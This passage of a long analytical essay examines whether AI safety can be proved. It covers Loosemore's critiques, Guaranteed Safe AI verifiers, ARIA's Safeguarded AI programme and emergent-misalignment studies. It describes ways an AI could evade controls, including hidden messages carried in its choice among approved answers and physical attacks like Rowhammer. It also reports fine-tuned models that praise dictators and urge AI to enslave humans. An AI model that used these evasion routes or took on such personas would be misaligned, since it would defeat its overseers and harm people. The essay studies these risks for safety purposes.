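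Taken literally, this is wrong for at least one large family of forms. An oscillator is a pattern that returns to its starting state after a fixed number of generations, its period. A computer could work through all finite patterns in order of size, run each a little further on every round, and print any that returned to its starting state. Given unlimited time, it would print every oscillator. The procedure is useless in practice because a ten-by-ten square of cells alone has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. Loosemore was asking for a mathematical derivation that would replace running the patterns, and nobody has one. It has also been proved that no program can predict the eventual fate of every starting pattern.

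But people have proved many things about particular patterns. One long-standing question was whether Life has oscillators of every period. In 2013, Mike Playle found the Snark, a pattern that turns a glider through a right angle and is ready for the next glider 43 generations later. Four Snarks can send gliders round a closed loop, and changing the size of the loop and the number of gliders in it can produce any period from 43 upwards. That left a limited number of shorter periods, each of which needed only one example. The last two missing periods were 19 and 41, and Nico Brown and colleagues (2023) completed the proof in *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic*.

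The part of this proof about long periods is a proof about a design, because it concerns gliders, reflectors and the time between arrivals, and hardly involves cells. A short computation connects it to the cells. Someone runs one Snark with one incoming glider and confirms that the glider leaves in the right direction and the Snark recovers. The result carries over to a loop of any size because a cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one generation, so parts that are far enough apart can disturb each other only through the gliders that pass between them.

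Elwyn Berlekamp, John Conway and Richard Guy had used the same approach in 1982 to show that Life can carry out any computation that a computer can. In their construction, a stream of gliders represents a string of bits, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that meet in the right way destroy each other, and a designer can use such collisions to build logic gates, then combine the gates into a computer. Someone who understands the gates can prove that a pattern built from them adds two numbers, though nothing in the rules of Life refers to numbers.

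So in Loosemore's own example, people have derived behaviour of the whole from the rules of the parts, and they did it as Wilson recommended, by choosing parts whose interactions they could control. One guarantee even covers patterns nobody designed. A dead cell needs three live neighbours to come to life, so live cells can spread by at most one cell per generation. After 1,000 generations, any pattern that began inside a given rectangle is still within 1,000 cells of it, however chaotic it has become. Like the budget rule, this guarantee rules out some outcomes but does little to predict which of the others will occur.

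The constructed patterns need empty space around them. A stray glider that hits a Snark at the wrong moment can destroy it, and the debris can wreck the rest of the loop. The proof of the loop's period assumes that no such glider arrives. But Loosemore's claim was about systems that develop while interacting with a real environment, and an AI that learns from people cannot be isolated in this way. The Game of Life shows that the local-global gap is not a general law, but it offers no example of a proof that still holds when anything outside can interact with the pattern.

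### A specification as large as the system

Loosemore's second argument would apply even to a system whose levels fitted together perfectly. It came out of a dispute at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, where Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, argued that the only safe AI would be one that reasoned in a consistent logic, because people could then verify that certain undesirable statements were false in it. Many of the AI researchers in the room heard this as advice to go back to 1960 and repeat decades of failure. Loosemore objected from the audience. One listener who agreed with him described his reply as long, rude and devastating. Loosemore denied being rude and recalled that Bringsjord had kept interrupting him, almost shouting that he should go back and learn elementary logic. Both accounts come from Bringsjord's opponents.

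Loosemore later wrote the argument down in the discussion that followed his essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. In the essay, he attacks predictions of doom, claiming that an AI that harmed people while trying to make them happy would be incoherent, and would probably notice the fault and make itself safer. So he rejected proof and also thought the danger was smaller than the advocates of proof did.

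Loosemore accepted specifications that only list rules about the form of a program, and he agreed that automatic checks can exclude whole classes of programming errors. But he argued that a specification of friendliness would have to state the full, open-ended meaning of "friendliness toward humanity". It would be about as large as the AI itself and would have its own bugs. Someone would then have to prove the specification correct, which would require another specification, and so on without end.

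The same regress arises for every specification, including the one-line specification for factoring that let a program return 1 and 14. In practice it stops when somebody reads the specification and judges that it matches what they meant. That judgement is informal and can be mistaken, but it is very reliable for a few lines about sorting a list.

The size of the specification makes the argument serious. Suppose a specification has 10,000 clauses, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. On average it will contain ten errors, and the chance of it having none is about one in 22,000. The arithmetic is the same as for a million changes to an AI's code, but machine checking does not help with errors in the specification, because the checker takes the specification as given. Some of the errors might be harmless, but a proof would not show which.

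A specification can be much shorter than the system that meets it, although Loosemore assumed that the two must be about the same size. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and "play a move that wins if there is one" adds a single line, yet nobody can build a program that meets this specification for every position. A short specification requires a short description of the goal, and nobody has found one for human good. Advocates of Friendly AI hoped to avoid writing a long one by having the AI work out what people would want if they knew more. That instruction is one sentence in English, but a formal version would have to define "people" and "would want" in terms that a machine can apply, or leave the machine to learn them. If the machine learned them, much of the content that Loosemore expected to find in the specification would be in what the machine had learned.

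Anyone willing to accept a weaker theorem can always use a smaller specification. The budget rule is one sentence long, and the owner can check it by reading it. Loosemore's argument does not apply to proofs of this kind, and he did not claim that it did. He had begun a paper on the subject but dropped it when someone told him that MIRI no longer claimed a rigorous proof of friendliness was possible.

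### Proofs about programs that do not use logic

Critics of Bringsjord also objected that the statements he wanted to verify described the world in human concepts such as tables and chairs. Such symbols don't map exactly onto the physical world. A vision system that labels ten objects a second with 99.99 per cent accuracy will make a mistake about every 17 minutes. That may be good enough for most work, but a proof that assumes the labels are correct gives no guarantee about what happens after the first mistake.

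Some defenders of Friendly AI answered that this confused building an AI that thinks by proving statements in logic with proving statements in logic about an AI, which may itself think quite differently. Decades of disappointing results with the first approach do not count against the second. Yudkowsky thought Bringsjord's claim might be correct or wildly incorrect, depending on what Bringsjord meant. He would not have said that only a logical system could be safe, but he still wanted a logical proof before anyone attempted recursive self-modification.

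The distinction is sound, as the purchasing program illustrates. Suppose the owner replaces the routine that chooses what to buy with a neural network that nobody understands. The network proposes an item, a few lines of ordinary code compare the new total with the budget, and only those lines can place an order. The earlier proof that spending never exceeds the budget still holds for every possible network. It doesn't require a symbol for ink or printers inside the network, because the theorem is about the total, which is still an explicit number in the design.

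The same move is harder to make for friendliness. A theorem that an AI acts for human good has to refer to humans and to what is good for them, so the specification contains these human concepts even if the AI never uses them. Somebody then has to say which states of the machine, or of the world outside it, the word "human" covers. The defenders' reply removes the objection that the AI would have to reason in logic, but the words in the theorem are still vague, as Loosemore predicts in his second argument.

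### Systems that nobody constructed by hand

The proofs about long-period oscillators and glider computers relied on parts that a designer had chosen and placed. A trained neural network has no such parts, but the Game of Life suggests that this doesn't rule out proof altogether. Computer searches found many of the game's oscillators, and the people who ran the searches often could not have said beforehand why those particular cells would work. Each of these patterns still has a very simple proof that it oscillates. To prove that a pattern has period 41, someone runs it for 41 generations and checks that it has returned to its starting state for the first time. It must then repeat forever, because the rules never change and nothing enters from outside.

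A system's history therefore matters less than whether a manageable amount of checking covers everything the system will do. Checking one period of a found oscillator covers its whole future. Checking each part of a constructed computer, and the rules for joining the parts, covers all its possible inputs. Usually neither kind of check works for a random starting pattern. People who have run very large numbers of these patterns can say which small objects will probably be left when the activity dies down, and roughly how often each appears, but to find out what one particular large pattern will do, they generally have to run it.

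An AI trained on data and released among people resembles the random pattern in the respects that matter to Loosemore's first argument. Its designers did not choose the parts that produce its behaviour, so they cannot work out that behaviour from the known functions of the parts. It also does not return to an earlier state from which everything repeats, since its users keep presenting it with new situations. For such a system, his conclusion is plausible as long as nobody finds parts in it whose interactions people can follow. But his claim that no guarantee is possible goes too far even here, because limits like the budget rule can hold however the system arrives at its decisions.

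## Guarantees about effects on the world

A third group of researchers wants to extend the purchasing program's budget check from spending to physical effects. An AI would propose actions, and a separate program would allow an action only if there was a proof that its consequences would stay within agreed limits. The proof would be about physical quantities, such as the water in a tank or the voltage on a power line, so nobody would need to prove anything about the AI's goals.

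In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the approach and argued that testing cannot replace it where a failure would be catastrophic. One of their examples was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had evaluated in detail over several months. Users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

### Three parts and a formula

Besides the AI, the definition requires a world model, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or something weaker, such as an estimate that approaches the true risk with more computing time.

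In the formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A single distribution would be enough for a fair die. The model returns a set because there are some things the modellers don't want to assign odds to, such as what a particular person will do. The verifier has to check every distribution in the set.

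Let π be the AI's policy, the rule that picks its next action from what it has observed so far. Let M be the set of world models that the designers allow for, φ the specification, and ε a small number. The guarantee is then:

for every m in M, P(φ is violated, given π and m) ≤ ε

The world model and the specification both belong to the level of effects on the world and use terms like temperature, distance or dose. The policy π describes the AI only by which outputs follow which observations, so nobody has to find a goal or a search inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the guarantee can hold even if the AI remains uninterpretable. The verifier is an ordinary program whose code someone has to trust or prove correct. The formula connects outputs directly with outcomes and bypasses the design level, where Yudkowsky and Wilson wanted the proof.

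### A limit on hot water

Suppose the owner of the purchasing program also lets it run her hot-water tank, to heat the water when electricity is cheap. She wants the water never to exceed 65°C. The program can request heating at any time, but a few lines of code, called the gate, allow only one minute of heating at a time, and only if the thermometer reads 60°C or less.

The world model consists of four assumptions. The thermometer is accurate to within 1 degree, the heater comes on only when the gate allows it, a minute of heating warms the water by at most 3 degrees, and nothing else warms it. The model leaves a great deal open, including exactly how fast the water warms, so it covers a full tank, a half-empty one and a day when the owner takes three baths.

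The proof is by induction on the minutes. The water starts below 65°C. If the gate allows heating, the thermometer read at most 60°C, so the water was at most 61°C and will reach at most 64°C. If the gate blocks heating, the water gets no warmer. The temperature therefore never exceeds 65°C, whatever commands the program sends.

The guarantee includes a probability because thermometers sometimes fail. Suppose the chance of an error above 1 degree is at most one in a billion in any minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of such an error during a year is at most about 0.00053, or one in 1,900, whether or not the errors are related. The owner can then set ε = 0.00053 in the formula for a year of use, with M containing every model that fits the assumptions.

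A specification about effects can also be easier to write than one about a system's parts. Nobody can formally define what it means for a car's vision system to classify every object correctly, but engineers can define a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues cite as routine examples guarantees that robots avoid collisions and proofs that a controller keeps a drone within a safe region.

### Harm to people

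Suppose the owner replaces the 65°C limit with "the program does no harm to people". The formula looks the same, but φ now contains a word that the model does not define.

The temperature limit does not cover much of what she means. A program that keeps the tank at 35°C satisfies the limit, but *Legionella* bacteria, which cause a sometimes fatal pneumonia, grow well at that temperature. An engineer can add a rule that the tank must reach 60°C once a day. That rule is also a narrow property, and a list of such rules will protect the owner only from dangers that someone has thought to include.

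A general specification would have to define harm, which requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. *Safeguarded AI* (Nora Ammann, 2026), the plan of a British research programme, gives as one example of a specification a bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. But suppose the boiler fails in December and the program does not order a repair. The house freezes, and the owner's elderly father falls ill. The program did nothing, so by this comparison it harmed nobody. The designers could compare it with a conscientious housekeeper instead, but then they would have to define one. They must also decide whether a cold bedroom counts as harm or only as discomfort, and how to weigh a small risk to the father against a large saving for the owner.

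Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise, though they point to theoretical proposals for both. They also call harm a vague predicate, because people sometimes disagree about whether someone was harmed. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Designers might instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find its beliefs, which means working at the design level that the approach was supposed to avoid.

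Another option is to define harm in the formula by the output of a trained neural network that classifies outcomes. Every term is then exact, but the theorem bounds only the probability that the network labels an outcome as harmful. A capable AI that searches for permitted actions may find some whose harmful outcomes the network labels as harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

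### What a superintelligence cannot do

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who both helped develop the framework, had made a bolder case the year before. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that proof is the strongest tool people have for controlling an AI far more intelligent than themselves, because no amount of intelligence lets anyone prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People could let an AI they do not trust find the proofs, because they could check them with a short program. A complete checker for one widely used proof language takes only 300 lines of code.

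They wanted such checks built into hardware, so that a drone, a graphics processor or a DNA synthesiser would not run an operation without a valid proof that it met its specification. They wrote that a system governed this way would comply because violating the rules was "provably physically impossible".

A proof applies only to the model of a machine, not to the physical machine itself. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. In one such attack, called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip over and over until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker changes data without writing to it, which a proof about the software assumes can't happen.

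Omohundro pointed out in 2013 that constraints imposed on an AI from outside hold relative to our model of the world, not the AI's. An AI that knew about Rowhammer before its designers did could take an action that their proof didn't cover. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs down to sensors, memory and processors whose specifications rest on physics. This would deal with the physical effects that people already know about, which is valuable because attackers mostly use those. It would not protect against effects that people don't know about, which matter most if the AI is a superintelligence.

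Tegmark and Omohundro also argued that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AIs will very likely find the weaknesses and exploit them. That is a good reason to want proofs for software that is open to attack, but it does not show that anyone can obtain them for the properties that matter most.

### From the model to the world

The most basic objection comes from Smith, who argued in a 1985 paper that a proof of correctness relates only two formal descriptions. Smith added that logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but no such theory of how the model relates to the world, which the computer acts on.

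Hot water rises, so the top of a real hot-water tank can be much hotter than the water around a thermometer near the bottom. The thermometer correctly reads 60°C there, while the owner draws water at 72°C from the top. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the proof wrongly represents the tank by a single temperature. Someone who works with tanks would be more likely to notice that mistake than an expert in logic.

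Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a guarantee is only as good as its world model. They reply that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can examine them. The reply is fair, and it makes Smith's objection a question about the evidence for the model. Proof doesn't help choose the model, which people have to check by measuring. If the owner is 99 per cent confident in her model of the tank, a proof that lowers ε to one in a million still leaves a risk of up to about 1 per cent, and lowering ε to one in a billion would hardly change that.

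The risk also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification for *n* steps under a world model with at most a *δ* chance of being wrong at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − *δ*)ⁿ. Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic to argue for proof, but here the possible errors are in the world model that the proof assumes, so a better proof can't improve the bound.

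Designers can shorten the period that the proof has to cover. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a system with an advanced controller and a simple backup that engineers trust. The verifier only has to show that, over the next two steps or so, the advanced controller will keep the system in states from which the backup could rescue it. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over. Monitors can also switch to the backup when events diverge from the model's predictions. For the tank, the backup would turn off the heater. The arrangement needs a safe state that the system can always reach in time, and it is hard to say what that would be for an AI that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts.

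### Sound models and useful ones

Ammann was replying in part to Andrew Dickson, who had argued that any guarantee would cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson also thought a proof would need detailed, complete data about the starting conditions. His example was the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but nobody had proved that it would land safely, or that a transistor would not fail on the way.

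Ammann's answer depends on the difference between a sound model and an exact one. A model is sound if everything it implies about the world is true, even if it implies very little. The assumption that heating warms the tank by at most 3 degrees a minute is sound even if the real figure is half a degree. The proof about the tank also required only that the water began below 65°C, not an exact starting temperature. So Dickson's demand for complete data is too strong, at least for limits of this kind.

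However, the more a sound model allows, the less anyone can prove from it. Suppose the specification is "nobody in the house gets scalded", and the modellers keep the model sound by allowing the people in the house to do anything. Then the model allows someone to boil a kettle and pour the water over his hand. The specification fails in that model whatever the program does, so the verifier will never approve any action. The modellers can assume that nobody boils a kettle, but then the guarantee doesn't hold when somebody does. Or they can require only that the *program* scald nobody, but then they need the definition of causation that was missing before.

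Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, made a similar complaint about the whole framework. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said its advocates had not solved the problem but had "just moved it around a bit", since they now have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time listing the dangers directly and asking why each would or wouldn't occur.

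Replacing a question about the AI with a question about the world helps only if the new question is easier to answer. It is easier for the hot-water tank, because nobody could predict the AI's requests, but a plumber can check the owner's four assumptions in an afternoon. For harm to people, the designers would have to answer a question about everything that can happen to a person, which is no easier than the question about the AI.

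Dalrymple and colleagues argue that accurate models must be possible even in hard cases. The scenarios that worry people most involve an AI that carries out complicated plans very reliably, which it can do only if the world is predictable enough to plan in. In such a world, it should also be possible to build a model accurate enough for a guarantee. This seems right about what is possible in principle, but the accurate model in the scenario belongs to the AI. People would have to build their own, or extract and check the AI's, and until they do, Omohundro's point from 2013 still applies.

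Ammann partly concedes this by limiting the claim. She says the framework is for systems too dangerous for people to deal with directly, but not so capable that they could discover and exploit new physical principles by reasoning alone. It suits fields that are scientifically well understood, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots, because language is too open, or for problems that depend on what individual people will do.

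People still have to read the AI's answers, though, and these may affect them in ways that no model of a power grid includes. If 1,024 schedules for the grid all meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry a hidden message of ten bits. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that no other answer meets the specification. The AI can then either give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have only one acceptable answer, but she would also accept an upper limit on how much information the choice can carry.

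One critic was still frustrated after attending the workshop where the framework was drafted. He wrote that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when asked why guarantees matter. He also thought runtime monitors would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. This seems mistaken, since people whose guarantee depends on a model have good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong. His complaint about scope is harder to answer. Ammann's best reply is that secure power grids and software would leave a dangerous AI, or a person using one, with fewer ways to do damage.

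### The DNA synthesiser

The participants applied these arguments to a machine that makes DNA to order. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that biochemical AIs should not synthesise designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson thought that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois had simulated only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

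Ammann proposed a sound shortcut. A virus has to enter human cells to infect anyone, so it would be enough to model each pairing of a protein the virus can make with a protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. The model would need to cover only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, not a whole body. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect people. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which enter cells by the same route.

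The shortcut checks that something cannot enter a human cell, which does not guarantee that it is safe for humans. A virus that destroyed the world's wheat would pass the check. Current modelling cannot establish even this narrower property, and Ammann says AI would have to provide much of the science for the plan.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro said that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. He said that he and Tegmark had never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine keeps to the list, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. This account is hard to reconcile with the wording of the 2023 paper, but it is the better proposal. It leaves the judgement about safety to the board, and nobody has proved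 that the board's list is right.

### Can values be stated formally?

Some critics think no amount of work will produce a specification of human good. Loosemore's regress of specifications was a practical version of this claim. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Peter Eckersley drew a mathematical version from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

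The best-known example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It starts with a million people whose lives have a welfare of 100. Adding another million with a welfare of 40, whose lives are well worth living, does not seem to make things worse if the original people are unaffected. Giving all two million a welfare of 75 then seems better, because the total rises from 140 million to 150 million and everyone is equal. So two million people at 75 are at least as good as one million at 100. After ten rounds of the same reasoning, about a billion people at a welfare of 5.6 are at least as good as the original million, and further rounds lead to vast populations whose lives are barely worth living. Most people reject that conclusion, although each step looks right.

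Philosophers have proved several theorems showing that no ranking of all possible populations can satisfy a short list of plausible moral principles. Eckersley concluded that AIs making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function that places every outcome on a single scale. He suggested instead using rankings that leave some pairs of outcomes undecided, or assigning probabilities to several rankings.

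The theorems are sound, but they concern complete rankings. A safety specification only has to separate acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, and the 65°C limit does not depend on how anyone compares populations. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a probability distribution over several specifications, which is close to Eckersley's remedy. The theorems would matter a great deal for a specification of human good that an AI was supposed to pursue everywhere and without limit. Such a specification would have to violate at least one principle on the list, and proving that the AI meets it would not make the violation more acceptable.

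*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more broadly that no fixed formal statement of values can keep an increasingly capable AI aligned. It gives three reasons. Facts about how people behave do not logically imply how anyone ought to behave. Human values are many and often conflict, and there is no common scale for weighing them. And any statement of values written now will fit badly with situations that advanced AI later creates.

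The gap between facts and values is a problem for an AI that learns values by observing behaviour, but less of one for a specification that people adopt, such as the tank owner's limit, which she did not derive from anything. The conflict between values rules out a single scale but allows a list of separate limits, at least until two of them conflict. The argument about new situations seems the strongest, because it applies even to narrow specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers should assume that powerful AI will change the conditions in which it operates. They suggest approving a system for a fixed period only, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. People could then revise the specification, but they would still have to notice what was wrong with it.

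### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

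The programme had three parts: a language and software for world models and proofs, machine learning to help build them, and applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) described nine teams working on applications. One Oxford project aimed to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, whose operators had not adopted a promising AI method because it lacked safety guarantees. Another aimed to verify AI systems that manage business processes.

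In November 2025 ARIA abandoned the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning part to the software tools. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall, which would protect connections over the open internet between parts of the power grid and similar infrastructure.

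ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for AI that controls physical systems and made cybersecurity its main concern, though it let the existing projects finish, according to its June 2026 web page *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann had by then replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser. In the plan of May 2026, Ammann gave a political reason for the change as well as a technical one. The original programme was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers, but timely international agreement had become less likely. ARIA was also inviting teams to build and verify security-critical software, or to attack it, with applications open until July 1.

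A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and chosen the most promising uses. It was working with companies to build and test them. Ammann still described the demonstrations as something to produce before the programme ends. In May and June 2026, ARIA published no report of an advanced AI controlling a physical system under the kind of guarantee in the formula.

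The change of direction is weak evidence about whether such guarantees are possible, because ARIA attributed it to the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, and did not report that the mathematics had failed. It moves the programme's main effort away from effects on the world and back towards software, where the specification is easiest to write and the world model has the least to cover. Dalrymple had become pessimistic about the timing. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told The Guardian that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

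## Statistical guarantees for systems without explicit symbols

The gate on the hot-water tank works with any program behind it, because its limit is a temperature that a thermometer can measure. Nobody has a measurable limit like this for friendliness, and a trained neural network contains no line of code that states its goal. Loosemore rejected proof because of the local-global gap, but he thought people could still be very confident in such a system by relying on statistics.

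In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) called his alternative to logical AI "swarm relaxation". Such a system would have a very large number of simple elements, many of which stand for nothing a person could name. Each element keeps adjusting its state to fit with the others. The elements are linked by weak constraints, each of which has a small influence on a decision but cannot settle it alone. Motivation would work in the same way, without an explicit goal statement that could be wrong. By contrast, a logical AI with the goal "maximise human happiness" might do something terrible because of one mistake in how it defines happiness.

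Loosemore pointed out that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion swarm relaxation systems already existed in the form of people. A critic replied that people counted as only one example, because human brains share an origin.

Loosemore didn't think people were safe, so in a mailing-list post, *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (Loosemore, 2011), he proposed copying the human motivation system without the parts that produce selfishness and aggression. He argued that an AI that began with empathy for humans would keep it, because any bizarre new motive would violate a great many constraints at once and the system would return to its earlier state. He thought that even a cosmic ray striking the motivation module was about as likely to give the AI violent motives as a ray striking a person was to give them a working third arm.

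In the discussion after his 2014 essay, Loosemore compared this confidence with what physicists know about a gas. Individual molecules can move in any way, but physicists can still describe the gas as a whole very precisely. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules. If each is equally likely to be in either half of the space, independently of the others, the chance that more than 50.0001 per cent are in the left half is less than one in a number 20 million digits long. Loosemore accepted that this kind of argument would not prove that the system behaves correctly, but he thought the system might be more reliable than any that people could prove things about.

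### A thousand weak constraints

Loosemore gave no calculation for an AI, but one can be made with a standard inequality. Suppose someone rebuilds the purchasing program in his style, and it evaluates a plan to spend the owner's savings on ink for a printer she has sold. A thousand weak constraints apply to the plan, including one that responds to the price, another to the quantity, and another to the absence of a printer. Each has a 30 per cent chance of missing the problem, and the program goes ahead only if at least half of them miss it.

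On average, 300 of the 1,000 constraints will miss the problem. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely it is that 500 or more will. If *n* independent constraints each miss the problem with probability *p*, the chance that a share of *p* + *t* or more miss it is at most e^(−2*nt*²). Here *n* is 1,000, *p* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.2, so the chance that the program buys the ink is at most e⁻⁸⁰, or about 2 in 10³⁵.

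Each constraint is wrong three times in ten, so the confidence comes from having many independent ones. With only ten constraints, the same formula gives a bound of 45 per cent.

Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that a shared cause disables all the constraints at once. For example, they may all rely on household records that still list the printer. The chance of buying the ink is then at most

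0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × e⁻⁸⁰ ≈ 0.01

The bound is now one in 100, and a million more constraints would not improve it.

A much milder shared cause can do the same damage. Suppose that in 1 per cent of situations something raises each constraint's chance of missing the problem from 30 to 60 per cent. Each constraint still works 40 per cent of the time in those situations, but a majority will almost certainly miss the problem, so the overall risk is again about 1 per cent. An engineer who checked the constraints in pairs would find a correlation of only about 0.004 between any two, and might reasonably treat them as independent.

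One reader of the 2014 essay raised this objection, doubting that errors in different constraints would be uncorrelated. Loosemore answered that the constraints in such systems are extremely independent. But in 2011 he had attributed the motivation system's stability to constraints that reinforce one another, and it is hard to see how they could be both independent and mutually reinforcing. Mutual reinforcement corrects a few stray errors, but it also spreads an error that most of the constraints share. Similarly, each atom in a piece of soft iron tends to line up with its neighbours, so a weak magnet held nearby can turn an enormous number of them together. Loosemore's argument depends on errors in an AI's constraints being independent, like the motions of molecules in the gas.

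Even with independent constraints, the calculation applies to the design level, because it counts how many parts react to a plan. It assumes that the parts usually react to plans that are bad for people. Someone would have to establish this by other means before using the figure of 30 per cent.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can use large language models to partly test the claim that no small cause can redirect a system of this kind, because these models' usual good behaviour comes from training.

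In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they fine-tuned the model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course.

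A second AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. By this measure, 20 per cent of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent of the answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how broad the effect was.

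Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and looked for a cause inside the model. They also got the result by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

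As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues used a second network to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million recurring patterns, known as features. One feature was especially active on text by morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, although its weights stayed the same. Subtracting it from the activations of fine-tuned models made those models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many kinds of character from its original training data, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers and who behaves badly on other subjects too.

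Later experiments compared features like this with random ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned. They then added a single feature to the activations of a model fine-tuned only on good advice, and in the most extreme case 62 per cent of its answers were misaligned. They also tried 50 random features in each of three models. Even at the most effective strength, these produced misaligned answers at an average rate of 0.2 per cent or less. Only about a fifth of the features chosen for their meaning worked.

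Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found something similar in a model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he identified a few directions in the model's activations that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. Random directions made no difference in either experiment. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that he separated the general misbehaviour from the narrow kind.

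These results support Loosemore's claim about the cosmic ray, since a random disturbance almost never gives a model coherent bad motives. But the evidence is against his claim that new motives could not take hold because they would break too many constraints. A change along the right direction affects many of the model's small influences together, as the shared cause does in the ink example.

### The reply that training changes many weights

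Loosemore said that no single element could hijack the system. His defenders could answer that fine-tuning adjusts a very large number of weights at once, so the experiments show only that a large change to a system has a large effect.

The reply is correct about single weights, and nobody has produced emergent misalignment by changing just one at random. But the size of a change depends on how one counts it. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with the simplest possible adapter, an add-on that changes one of the model's many tables of weights. A table with 5,120 rows and columns contains about 26 million weights. This type of adapter changes all of them, but in a single pattern that 10,240 numbers can describe. Adding a feature to the activations changes no weights.

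The reply also concedes that training changes the constraints together, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires them to fail independently. Companies train their models repeatedly, so such changes are much more common than errors caused by cosmic rays.

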